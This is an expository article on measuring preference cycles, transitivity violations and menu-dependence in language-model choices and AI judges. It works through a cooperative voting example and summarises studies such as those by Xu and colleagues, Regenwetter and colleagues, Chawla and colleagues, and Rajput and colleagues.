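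The cyclic share is above zero even when the population is unanimous. If all 100 members rank the projects A, B, C, every margin is 100. Scores that matched the margins for A over B and B over C would give A a margin of 200 over C, which is impossible with 100 members. HodgeRank assigns the mismatch to the cyclic part, which makes up 11 per cent of the total even though there is no cycle.

An evaluator can apply the same method to a model by using the share of repeated runs in which the model picks each option. When some pairs are missing, HodgeRank also separates cycles that appear in triads from longer ones, like the cycle of four above.

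### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

Much of the research on cycles, like that on order effects, concerns models that judge texts. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare other models' answers to about 800 instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. Within each of four trios of models, some closely matched in quality and some not, each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order. Xu and colleagues averaged the probabilities the judge gave each answer and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

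| Judge | Violations, with the tie band | Violations, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3.98% to 8.45% | 0.25% to 2.86% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.87% to 22.86% | 0.25% to 1.99% |

The columns differ so much because a judge can violate transitivity without producing a cycle, for example by preferring A to B and B to C but declaring A and C equal. Of the 27 possible combinations of wins, ties and losses among three options, 14 violate transitivity, and only two of those are cycles. The chance level of one in four therefore applies to the rates without the band, and both judges' rates were far below it.

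GPT-3.5-Turbo is probably less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo, although the two look similar in the right-hand column. Xu and colleagues also used a "soft" measure that does not depend on the threshold for calling a tie. It uses the judge's probabilities for two pairs to calculate what the third should be if each answer had a fixed quality, then compares that with the judge's actual probability. On this measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about twice as badly as GPT-4-Turbo. Xu and colleagues suspect that its verdicts followed other fixed biases, which can produce a consistent ranking unrelated to quality.

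#### The share due to position bias

To see how much position bias contributed, Xu and colleagues separated the instructions where all three verdicts stayed the same after an order swap from those where at least one changed. GPT-4-Turbo had the most violations, 68, when the three models were closely matched. Of these, 67 came from the roughly 590 instructions with at least one unstable verdict and one came from the 217 with stable verdicts.

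Position bias may not have caused all 67. When two answers are almost equally good, a judge is more likely both to reverse its verdict after a swap and to contradict itself across pairs. Xu and colleagues argue that the violations left among stable verdicts have a second cause, which is that the judge's criteria shift from one comparison to the next. In this trio, their argument rests on a single instruction.

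Xu and colleagues also tested averaging the verdicts from both orders of each pair instead of showing the pair in a random order. Averaging reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17 to 44 per cent, with the smallest reduction for the closely matched trio. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations, because many of the model's averages landed near 0.5 and counted as ties. Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging helps stronger judges, but GPT-4-Turbo was the only stronger judge they tested.

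#### Reasoning and ties

Xu and colleagues also tried different prompts on the closely matched trio, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

| Prompt | Instructions with stable verdicts | Violations, with the tie band | Violations, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Direct answer with a checklist of criteria | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 301 | 153 | 47 |
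| Reasoning, with ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |

Asking the judge to reason first (chain-of-thought prompting) made its verdicts less sensitive to order but doubled the number of violations. Liu and colleagues also found that all ten of their models produced more cycles among sets of five summaries when they reasoned first. Llama-3-8B's share of sets without a cycle fell from 91.0 to 65.0 per cent. The researchers suggest that a model may apply a different standard to each pair when it reasons about each one separately.

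Averaging across the two answer orders may also explain part of the increase that Xu and colleagues saw. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that judges that reasoned first put nearly all their probability on one answer. If such a judge reverses its verdict when the answers are swapped, the two orders average to almost exactly 0.5. With the tie band this counts as a tie, and without it a tiny difference decides the winner more or less at random. A judge that doesn't reason first may lean strongly one way in one order and weakly the other way in the second, so the average still favours one answer. All these experiments used models now several generations old, so the size of the effect in current reasoning models is unknown.

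Xu and colleagues also conclude that allowing ties increases violations. Without the tie band, the count rises from 47 to 92. With the band, it falls from 153 to 144, but when the judge also has a checklist, it rises from 177 to 193. The secretary should still let the model answer "neither", since forcing an answer can create a cycle from tied votes, but she should count cycles separately from violations that involve a tie.

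#### When one option serves as the baseline

Cycles matter in practice because many benchmarks compare every model with one fixed baseline instead of with every other model. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each in turn as the baseline, and only 20 per cent kept the same position in every ranking. Yet once they averaged each pair's results over all instructions and both orders, no cycles remained. The rankings changed because of smaller mismatches between win rates. For example, GPT-4-Turbo won 50 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the two should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68 per cent and GPT-4-Turbo won 72 per cent.

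With the cooperative's majorities, the choice of baseline decides the whole ranking. Ranking the projects by their margins against A gives the order C, A, B. Using B as the baseline gives A, B, C, and using C gives B, C, A. A secretary who used the roof insulation as the baseline would put the playground first without finding out that the playground loses to the bicycle store by 50 votes.

### Removing contradictions from training data

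Developers often train small judge models on the verdicts of larger ones, which can pass on the larger model's contradictions. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried removing these contradictions before training. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare several models' answers to each question in both orders and drew the verdicts as a graph, with a two-way arrow wherever the order changed the verdict. They looked for groups in which following the arrows can lead from any answer to every other. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with this ranking.

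About 80 per cent of the data remained after cleaning. Yu and colleagues trained one version of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge on all the verdicts and another on the cleaned set. Non-transitivity was 64.28 per cent in the first version and 50.50 per cent in the second, but agreement with human evaluators improved by only 0.6 percentage points.

These percentages are much higher than those of Xu and colleagues because Yu and colleagues count every answer that belongs to a cyclic group, however few verdicts create the cycle. By this measure, the first model in the table of five projects scores 100 per cent because its single odd verdict, E over A, links all five projects in a loop, even though only 30 per cent of its triads are circular. Two-way arrows can also create a group that contains ties but no strict cycle.

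### Do more capable models produce fewer cycles?

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, measured cycles in 20 models' choices of what to work on. In one experiment, a model chose which of two Quora-style questions to answer, then answered it. Each model made 900 such choices between questions from ten categories. More capable models tended to have a smaller share of circular triads. The logarithm of that share had a correlation of −0.67 with a general index of capability.

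Some of this trend reflects position bias, since the cycle counts used the raw choices and the weaker models often favoured one slot. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong bias, the correlation for the remaining 14 was −0.60, but the rank correlation was only −0.43, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). In a second experiment, where models chose between professional tasks such as those of lawyers or estate agents, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25 among 13 models, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they consider choices incoherent whether the cause is position bias or something else. That is reasonable for a measure of overall coherence, but it leaves open whether more capable models have more coherent preferences or are just less sensitive to order.

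These were the models' own choices, with no population to describe, so the trend may not carry over to arbitration. For a description task with the 40/35/25 profile, the trend should reverse, because a more capable arbiter should count the rankings more accurately, and an accurate count gives a cycle.

### Cause and population

Counting cycles does not identify their cause, which can even be the method used to turn a model's output into verdicts. Wang, Zhang and Choi point out that some ways of comparing a judge's scores allow cycles even if the judge rates each text separately. Suppose a model rates each project on a scale from 1 to 9 and is equally likely to give A a 2, 4 or 9, B a 1, 6 or 8, and C a 3, 5 or 7. If the secretary draws one rating for each project in a pair and picks the higher, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. All three projects average 5, so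 comparing averages would give three ties and no cycle.

The count also doesn't measure whether the verdicts match the members' preferences. A model that correctly reports the cooperative's three majorities produces a circular triad, the only one possible with three options, so its coefficient of consistence is 0. If it instead answers A over B, B over C and A over C, its coefficient is 1, even though the last verdict contradicts the majority.

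## Telling random error from a mixture of consistent rankings

Suppose the secretary asks about each pair of projects once, in separate sessions, and the verdicts form a cycle. The model may usually rank the projects A, B, C and have made one error. It may give these same three verdicts every time she asks. Or it may have several consistent rankings and use one at random to answer each question, so the cycle mixes verdicts from different rankings.

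To separate these explanations, she has to ask each question many times, each time in a new session, and record how often each project wins. The table shows what she would find with four imaginary models, all given the 40/35/25 profile. The last column is the chance that asking each of the three questions once produces a cycle.

| How the model answers | A over B | B over C | C over A | Chance of a cycle |
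|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the ranking A, B, C but errs 10% of the time | 90% | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Counts the rankings correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picks a member at random for each question and gives that member's answer | 65% | 75% | 60% | 33% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The model that copies a random member uses only consistent rankings, yet it produces a cycle a third of the time. Although the mixture of rankings explains these cycles, the model is still a poor arbiter for a description task, because 35 per cent of its answers about A and B contradict the majority.

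### Conditions on the choice probabilities

Let P(A,B) be the probability that the model chooses A over B. Researchers use three conditions to test whether such probabilities are consistent.

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least one half, P(A,C) is at least one half.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: in the same case, P(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C).
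- Triangle inequality: P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) is at most 1.

Each condition must hold for every assignment of the letters to the options. Weak transitivity means the model's more frequent verdicts form a ranking, perhaps with ties. Strong transitivity follows if every option has one fixed score and the model adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score before comparing options. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the widest, so the verdict between A and C should be the most reliable.

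If the model draws a consistent ranking at random for each question, its choice probabilities satisfy the triangle inequality. Because P(A,C) is 1 − P(C,A), this is equivalent to P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) adding up to at most 2. A single model's answers are then subject to the same limit as the majorities in a cycle among the cooperative's members.

With the cooperative's shares, P(A,B) is 0.65, P(B,C) is 0.75 and P(A,C) is 0.40. Weak transitivity fails because 0.40 is below one half, and strong transitivity fails because it is below 0.75. But 0.65 + 0.75 − 0.40 is exactly 1, the most the triangle inequality allows, so a mixture of rankings can explain the cycle. Only one mixture fits, because the shares for A over B, B over C and C over A total 2, which requires every ranking in the mixture to agree with two of those three verdicts. The only such rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A,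 B, and the shares fix their weights at 40, 35 and 25 per cent. Away from the limit, many mixtures fit equally well. For example, the coin-flipper's shares could come from using A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half.

A model exactly at the limit will often appear to exceed it by chance. If the secretary runs each question 20 times, the three observed shares will add up to more than 2 nearly half the time. She could reject a mixture at the usual 5 per cent level only if the total reached about 2.3.

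### Tests on people

Psychologists faced this problem before language models existed. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, because she chooses whichever place is closer to where she has just taught, which depends on the day of the week. Another adviser picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and A over C 70 per cent. His choices look more consistent and satisfy weak transitivity, but they break the triangle inequality because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. If he were choosing by distance, he would pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

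Regenwetter and colleagues argue that researchers had often mistaken the first adviser's pattern for irrationality. The best-known evidence came from a 1969 study by Amos Tversky. He selected eight people from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles, then asked them to choose repeatedly between five gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that six of the eight had choice shares outside the triangle inequality's limits, but only one person's violation was statistically significant.

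They then ran the experiment on 18 people without any such selection, using three sets of gambles and 20 choices per pair. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets, both from the same person, significantly violated the triangle inequality, and chance alone would produce two or three. The test was sensitive enough to detect large violations, since it rejected the mixture 76.6 per cent of the time in simulations with choice probabilities drawn at random from outside the limits.

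The experiment also shows that the number of cycles is a poor guide to their cause. The two data sets that failed the test contained 29 and 46 circular triads, while 12 of those that passed contained more than 29. We should expect this if some people were close to indifferent, since the coin-flipper in the table produces many cycles and easily satisfies the triangle inequality.

However, the test cannot show for certain whether an adviser's rankings are consistent. An adviser with a consistent ranking can fail because the test does not allow for errors on top of the mixture. The second adviser, for example, could have the fixed ranking A, B, C but make more mistakes on one pair (30 per cent) than on the others (10 per cent). An adviser with cyclic preferences can also pass. If the preferences ran in a cycle half the time and in the reverse cycle the other half, the adviser would choose each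 option in a pair 50 per cent of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a mixture of cyclic preferences, but they consider a mixture of rankings the simpler explanation.

Some of the cycles in people's choices also appear to be systematic. Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's task and report that many individuals violated weak transitivity in a predictable way. Either a mixture of consistent rankings or a fixed rule for weighing a gamble's prize against its odds can produce such violations.

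Asking all three questions in one session would provide further evidence. Birnbaum (2011) notes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that Regenwetter and colleagues assume a new random draw for every choice. If a model instead keeps one ranking for a whole session, its verdicts within that session should never form a cycle, even if the ranking changes between sessions. This test works only if earlier answers don't affect later ones.

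### The same gambles with language models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave gambles from the human experiments to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They presented five sets of five gambles in six formats, such as with the odds as fractions or percentages. Each model chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times per format, ten times in each order. The researchers compared weak transitivity and the mixture of rankings with an unrestricted alternative for every combination of model, gamble set and format. They counted a violation when the data favoured the alternative by a factor of more than about three.

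The models' choices violated the mixture condition in ten of 300 tests and weak transitivity in one of 300. All 11 violations came from versions that Meta had tuned for chat or instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Passing both tests does not show that the other models had coherent preferences, because Song and colleagues combined the two orders of each pair. A model that always chose the first gamble would have looked undecided and passed.

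A year later, the same team found far more violations. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) tested 20 models and read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling. This removed sampling error, so they counted every violation, however small. Out of 30 tests per condition, the models satisfied weak transitivity between 9 and 30 times, and Gemma 3 27B satisfied the triangle inequality only five or six times.

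Untuned models did better than tuned ones on the triangle inequality (28.5 passes against 24.9 on average) but worse on weak transitivity (19.9 against 24.4). A likely reason is that their probabilities were closer to 50 per cent. A model that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 51 per cent of the time each violates weak transitivity but stays well within the triangle inequality's limit. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, increased the average number of passes on the triangle inequality from 25.2 to 28.1. Song and colleagues attribute this to probabilities moving towards 50 per cent, not to greater coherence.

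Many of the remaining cycles ran in the same direction. The gambles ranged from a small chance of a larger prize to a better chance of a smaller one, for example from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Tversky had proposed that people choose the better odds unless the odds are nearly equal, when they choose the larger prize. Someone who follows this rule prefers the larger prize in every neighbouring pair but the better odds when comparing the two ends of the range, which makes a cycle. Of the 330 cycles among 6,000 triads, 222 ran in this direction and 108 in the other. One model, Qwen 3 30B, accounts for 54 of the 222, but 14 of the 20 models had more cycles in this direction and only five had more in the other. Errors that favoured neither direction would not produce this imbalance.

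Song and colleagues also showed 12 of the models their ten most recent choices before each new question. The average number of passes fell from 26.4 to 16.7 for the triangle inequality and from 22.7 to 11.1 for weak transitivity. Llama 2 13B passed the triangle test between 0 and 30 times, depending on the order of the questions. Cycles within a single session may therefore come from the session itself, which makes it harder to use a session to check whether a model sticks to a single ranking.

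### Looking for several rankings in one model

The triangle inequality can show that a mixture is possible, but not which rankings it contains. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Chawla, Thompson and Young, tries to recover those rankings. Seven open-weight models made forced choices in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on how self-driving cars should behave. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The models saw every pair in both orders under four versions of the prompt, with random labels.

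#### The transitivity deficit

The researchers began by testing whether one ranking with random noise could explain the choices. They sorted the items by their average share of wins, which is a form of Borda score. For each set of three items *i*, *j*, *k* in that order, they calculated how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity:

Shortfall = max(0, max(P(*i*,*j*), P(*j*,*k*)) − P(*i*,*k*))

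The average shortfall is the deficit. To see how large it would be by chance, the researchers simulated 1,000 data sets in which the probability of choosing one item over another depended only on the gap between their average win shares. The observed deficit was significantly larger than in the simulations for nearly every model and task. This remained true when they analysed each prompt version and order separately, so pooling different prompts does not fully explain it. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

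The formula misses some cycles, including the cooperative's. The average win shares are 0.55 for B, 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C, so the order is B, A, C. P(B,A) is 0.35, P(A,C) is 0.40 and P(B,C) is 0.75. The larger of the first two is below 0.75, so the deficit is zero even though the majorities form a cycle. If five members switched from B, C, A to C, A, B, the majorities would keep their directions and become 70, 70 and 60. The order by average share would become A, B, C, and the deficit would rise to 0.30. The formula detects a cycle of three only when the sorted order follows the cycle's direction, so a low deficit is weak evidence that there are no cycles.

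A high deficit is more informative, but it can arise without several distinct rankings. Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity. This is true of the models they define, in which each item has one score and the noise is independent and identically distributed. But the term often covers any random draw of utilities. Drawing a random member of the cooperative fits this broader definition and violates even weak transitivity.

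Strong transitivity can also fail when a model is less sure about some items than others. Suppose A always scores 2 and B always scores 1, while C's score follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The model then picks A over B every time, B over C 69 per cent of the time and A over C 84 per cent of the time. Strong transitivity would require it to pick A over C every time. This is a mixture of rankings, because C's position varies, but it would be odd to describe that as several competing points of view.

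#### The mixture model

The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five score lists, which they call components. For each comparison, the mixture picks component *k* with probability π*ₖ*. With probability α*ₖ* it flips a fair coin, and otherwise it uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores θ into a probability of winning:

P(*i*,*j*) = Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ* [α*ₖ*/2 + (1 − α*ₖ*) / (1 + exp(θ*ⱼₖ* − θ*ᵢₖ*))]

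They summarised the weights as an effective number of components, exp(−Σ π*ₖ* ln π*ₖ*), which is 1 when one component has all the weight and 5 when five share it equally. The cooperative's blocs, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, would score 2.95. An asterisk in the table marks the four fits in which the estimation procedure had not settled on a reliable answer.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
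|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

A mixture with more components will always fit the same data at least as well, so the researchers also tested how well it predicted choices it hadn't been fitted to. They left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the rest and predicted the missing choices. In most cases the mixture predicted as well as or better than a single list of scores, with or without the coin flips. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives.

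For jokes and city populations the gains were small or absent. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to fits close to a single component, but in the table most models' fits on both tasks are not close to one. OLMo's count of 4.86 components for city populations therefore needs further evidence to support it. That figure is also near the maximum of five, and when the researchers tested their method on artificial data, it recovered the scores less accurately with five components. It did worse still when the components resembled one another or when coin flips dominated.

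The mixture also leaves some of the deficit unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one component, even though the deficit test had rejected a single ranking with independent noise. The clearest case is OLMo's choices about half-lives, which had one of the largest deficits in the study and an effective count of 1.00.

Violations of strong transitivity could also come from correlated noise rather than separate value systems, since a model's scores for similar items may rise and fall together. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated noise from a mixture. The predictive gains are good evidence that one score per item with independent noise is too simple for some of these models, but the evidence that the components correspond to distinct perspectives inside a model is much weaker.

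### A single ranking and a divided public

The researchers also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine. The largest component, with 59 per cent of the weight, spared children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. A second, with 26 per cent, roughly reversed this, sparing doctors and executives and sacrificing children and pregnant women. The remaining 15 per cent followed neither pattern. These are shares of comparisons pooled across many people, so it does not follow that 59 per cent of people hold the first view.

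Gemma 4 31B had only one component, and its ranking resembled that of the largest human component (a rank correlation of 0.68). Someone who treated its choices as a summary of public opinion would see a fairly coherent moral ranking and miss the nearly opposite pattern that accounts for 26 per cent of the human comparisons. The model was giving its own choices, not describing other people's, so this was not an error. But it means that an evaluator can't infer that a population agrees just because a model is consistent.

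An evaluator also cannot infer a conflict of values from a mixture. Cities have one correct order by population, yet four of the seven models had more than two effective components when ranking them. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st in its main component and third in two others with a combined weight of 41 per cent. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as persistent confusion about particular items.

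Counting the cooperative's rankings is also a factual task. If a model sometimes reads only the top of the secretary's list and sometimes only the bottom, its answers could split into two consistent rankings, each matching some of the members. The model might then seem to be responding to the members' disagreement, but the secretary could expose the miscount by shuffling the list and checking the answers against the full set of rankings.

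## When adding or removing an option changes the choice

Suppose the secretary asks the model to pick one of the three projects, and it picks the bicycle store (B). The council then refuses permission for the playground (C). She asks again without it, and the model picks the roof insulation (A). The Borda count gives the same two answers, although the reversal looks like a fault because no member has changed their mind and the project that dropped out was not the winner. The Borda count puts B first among the three projects, but with two projects it always agrees with the majority, which prefers A to B.

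### Conditions on choices from different menus

Economists call the set of options on offer a menu. They use several conditions to test whether choices from different menus fit together.

- Contraction consistency (Sen's property alpha): an option that the arbiter picks from a menu is still its pick after other options drop out.
- Expansion consistency (property gamma): an option that the arbiter picks from each of two menus is also its pick from the two menus combined. A different version, property beta, concerns ties. If the arbiter picks two options jointly, then after new options join the menu it must still pick both or neither.
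- Path independence: splitting a menu into parts, picking from each part and then picking among the winners gives the same result as picking from the whole menu at once. The economist Charles Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several sets of axioms for this condition.

If an arbiter picks exactly one option from every possible menu, contraction consistency and path independence are equivalent. Both hold if and only if the arbiter always picks the highest available option in a single ranking. Gamma follows from them but is weaker. In the cooperative, for example, each project wins one pair and loses one, so an arbiter that follows the majority on pairs satisfies gamma whatever it picks from all three.

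An arbiter can violate beta even when its answers are accurate. In the evenly split cooperative, 50 members rank the projects C, A, B and 50 rank them B, C, A. Suppose the arbiter leaves out a project only if a majority prefers another one on the menu. It will name both A and B when the menu contains just those two. Adding C changes the answer to B and C, because everybody prefers C to A. This violates beta because A drops out while B stays.

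### Three conditions that share a name

Writers use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for three different conditions.

| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's | How people rank the other options | The collective order of A and B |
| Luce's | The menu | The ratio between the probabilities of picking A and B |
| Contraction consistency | The menu, when options the arbiter did not pick drop out | The pick |

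The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that each option has a fixed strength *v*, and that the probability of picking it is its strength divided by the total strength of the menu:

P(A) = *v*ᴀ ÷ Σ *v*

Adding an option raises the total, which lowers P(A) and P(B) in the same proportion and leaves their ratio alone.

An arbiter can meet one of these conditions and break another. Pairwise majority voting meets Arrow's condition, because the result for A and B depends only on how the members rank those two, but in the cooperative it conflicts with contraction consistency. Another arbiter might calculate the Borda totals once, from the full rankings, and then pick the option on the menu with the highest total. It meets contraction consistency because it always uses the order B, A, C, but the totals break Arrow's condition.

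A model that picks a member at random and chooses that member's favourite available project violates Luce's condition. With all three projects available, it picks A 40 per cent of the time and C 25 per cent, a ratio of 1.6. If the bicycle store is removed, the 35 members who ranked it first switch to C. The model still picks A 40 per cent of the time but now picks C 60 per cent, a ratio of 0.67. Every member is consistent and counts equally, so violating Luce's condition is not a fault in itself.

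### Why following the majority breaks contraction consistency

Suppose an arbiter follows the majority whenever only two projects are available, and must also pick one when all three are. The table lists each possible pick from the three, along with one other project that is then removed.

| Pick from all three | Project removed | Contraction consistency requires | The majority prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
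| A | B | A over C | C over A, 60 to 40 |
| B | C | B over A | A over B, 65 to 35 |
| C | A | C over B | B over C, 75 to 25 |

Every pick fails, so no arbiter can follow these majorities and be contraction consistent. Naming several joint winners doesn't help, because each one would have to remain a winner after the same removals. The arbiter can only decline to pick from the full menu or override the majority on some pair. The same argument applies to any profile in which every option loses to some other option.

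This affects how an evaluator should read a violation score. One natural score is:

Contraction violation rate = smaller menus on which the pick changes although the original pick is still available ÷ all smaller menus on which the original pick is still available

With three projects, the original pick appears in two of the pairs. In the cooperative, it wins the majority vote in one pair and loses it in the other, so an arbiter that follows every majority has a violation rate of 50 per cent. A model that picks at random also averages 50 per cent. A model that always uses the ranking A, B, C has a violation rate of zero, but it has to choose A over C even though 60 members prefer C.

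### Each project wins under some agenda

An agenda is the order in which options face each other in successive votes. With three projects there are three agendas, since two projects face each other first and the winner faces the third. The table assumes that members vote according to their rankings.

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 65 to 35 | C beats A, 60 to 40 | C |
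| B beats C, 75 to 25 | A beats B, 65 to 35 | A |
| C beats A, 60 to 40 | B beats C, 75 to 25 | B |

The project that enters last always wins. A secretary who wanted the playground could get it by holding it back until the second vote. This violates path independence, although every member's ranking is consistent and every count is correct. A model can also set an agenda without anyone intending it, for example by narrowing 40 proposals in batches of ten and then comparing the batch winners.

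None of this happens when a Condorcet winner exists. If 11 members of the 35-member bloc switch to the ranking A, B, C, the cycle ends and A wins under all three agendas. A majority-following arbiter would also pick A from every menu that contains it. Whether a reversal is a fault or unavoidable therefore depends on the population, and a tester can't interpret a menu test without knowing whether the majority relation is cyclic.

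The tester may also need to know which rule the arbiter is supposed to follow. If 60 members rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A, then A is the Condorcet winner with or without C. The Borda count picks B when C is available, by 140 points to A's 120, but picks A once C drops out.

### A protocol for testing menus

The secretary first fixes the profile of rankings. She can leave all the rankings in the prompt and state which projects are available, or she can delete the unavailable project from every ranking. She should use one method throughout, because B has a higher Borda total than A under the full rankings but a lower one under the shortened rankings.

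Next, she can remove projects or add three kinds of option: one that everyone ranks last, one that everyone considers slightly worse than an existing project (a dominated option), and one that is nearly identical to an existing project. The members rank each added option without changing their order of A, B and C. The additions below therefore leave the majorities between A, B and C unchanged, but two of them change the result under a reasonable rule.

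| Added option | Most first places | Highest Borda total |
|---|---|---|
| None | A (40) | B (110) |
| Solar panels, which everyone ranks last | A (40) | B (210) |
| Thinner insulation, which everyone ranks just below A | A (40) | A (205) |
| A near-copy of A, which half the members in effect prefer to A | B (35) | A and its copy (155 each) |

The last row assumes that 20 of the 40 members who ranked A first now put the copy first, so the bicycle store overtakes both. In the row above it, A gains 100 points because every member ranks it above the thinner insulation, while B gains only 35. The solar panels are the best control of the three, since they shouldn't change the answer under any of these rules.

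She then runs every menu many times, in varied display orders, and compares the change in the model's picks with the repeat baseline. She should look for changes in both directions, because a dominated option can help either the project that dominates it (the attraction effect) or that project's rival (the repulsion effect). *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) cites evidence of the repulsion effect in people. A test for attraction alone would miss it, and averaging over several decoys could cancel the two effects out.

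The test should check that the model recognises the thinner insulation as worse. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models compared options with different expected returns and risks. When one option was better on both, the models picked it in all 1,260 comparisons. When the two options were designed to be equally attractive, position decided 42 per cent of the choices. The added option should therefore be clearly worse than its target, and the secretary needs balanced orders most when the original projects are nearly equal in appeal.

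Finally, she checks the picks against the rule she told the model to use. If the rule was to compare Borda totals from the available projects, switching from B to A after the thinner insulation appears is correct. If the rule was to choose the project with the most first places, picking B was an error, because A was already ahead.

### A test of 299,463 calls

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested whether the probability a model gives an option depends on the other options listed. The model, jev-1.13.0, is a commercial service that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each. The researchers pre-registered their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before collecting the data.

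The task was to classify texts, such as customers' messages to a bank, by choosing a label. For each text, the researchers took the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third. They used all six orders of the three labels and focused on 647 contested texts, for which both original labels had received a probability of at least 0.05 in a preliminary run.

They measured the change in the log-odds of the correct label against its rival. Luce's condition predicts no change. Because two identical calls often returned different probabilities, the researchers ran each list twice and corrected the squared change for random variation:

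Squared excess = (change in log-odds)² − (*r*₂² + *r*₃²)/2

Here *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the differences between repeat runs with two labels and with three labels, respectively. If the noise is independent from call to call, the average of this quantity is the square of the systematic shift. The table gives the square root of that average for the two main data sets, along with the average direction of the shift when the new label came last. The final column covers all the banking messages, contested or not.

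| Added label | Typical size of shift | Average shift towards the correct label | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 to 0.23 | +0.046 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20 to 0.21 | +0.034 | 5.8% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26 to 0.31 | +0.008 | 5.3% |
| Similar to the rival | 0.24 to 0.32 | +0.099 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.43 to 0.52 | +0.360 | 14.7% |

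All ten shifts (five labels in two data sets) were statistically significant. A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 70 per cent to about 63 or 76 per cent, depending on its direction. When the same call was repeated, the top choice changed only 1 per cent of the time. The 14.7 per cent figure for the paraphrase probably includes cases where the model switched from the rival to the paraphrase, which would not violate contraction consistency because the model chose the new option.

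The most telling result is that unrelated labels moved the odds between the original labels, even though they received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability and so could have taken almost nothing from either. If a probability is meant to be the chance that a label is correct, adding a label that is certainly wrong should not change the odds between the others. Luce's condition is therefore a fair standard here, although it would be a poor one for the shares of a divided population.

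Before the paraphrase was added, the correct label had an average probability of 0.656. Under Luce's rule, an exact copy of the rival would be as strong as the rival and lower the correct label's probability to about 0.49. Elimination by aspects, Amos Tversky's 1972 theory, predicts that the copy would take half the rival's share and nothing from the correct label. With the paraphrase added, the correct label kept 0.640, close to Tversky's prediction, but the paraphrase received only about a third of the share it split with the rival, so the model treated it as a partial substitute.

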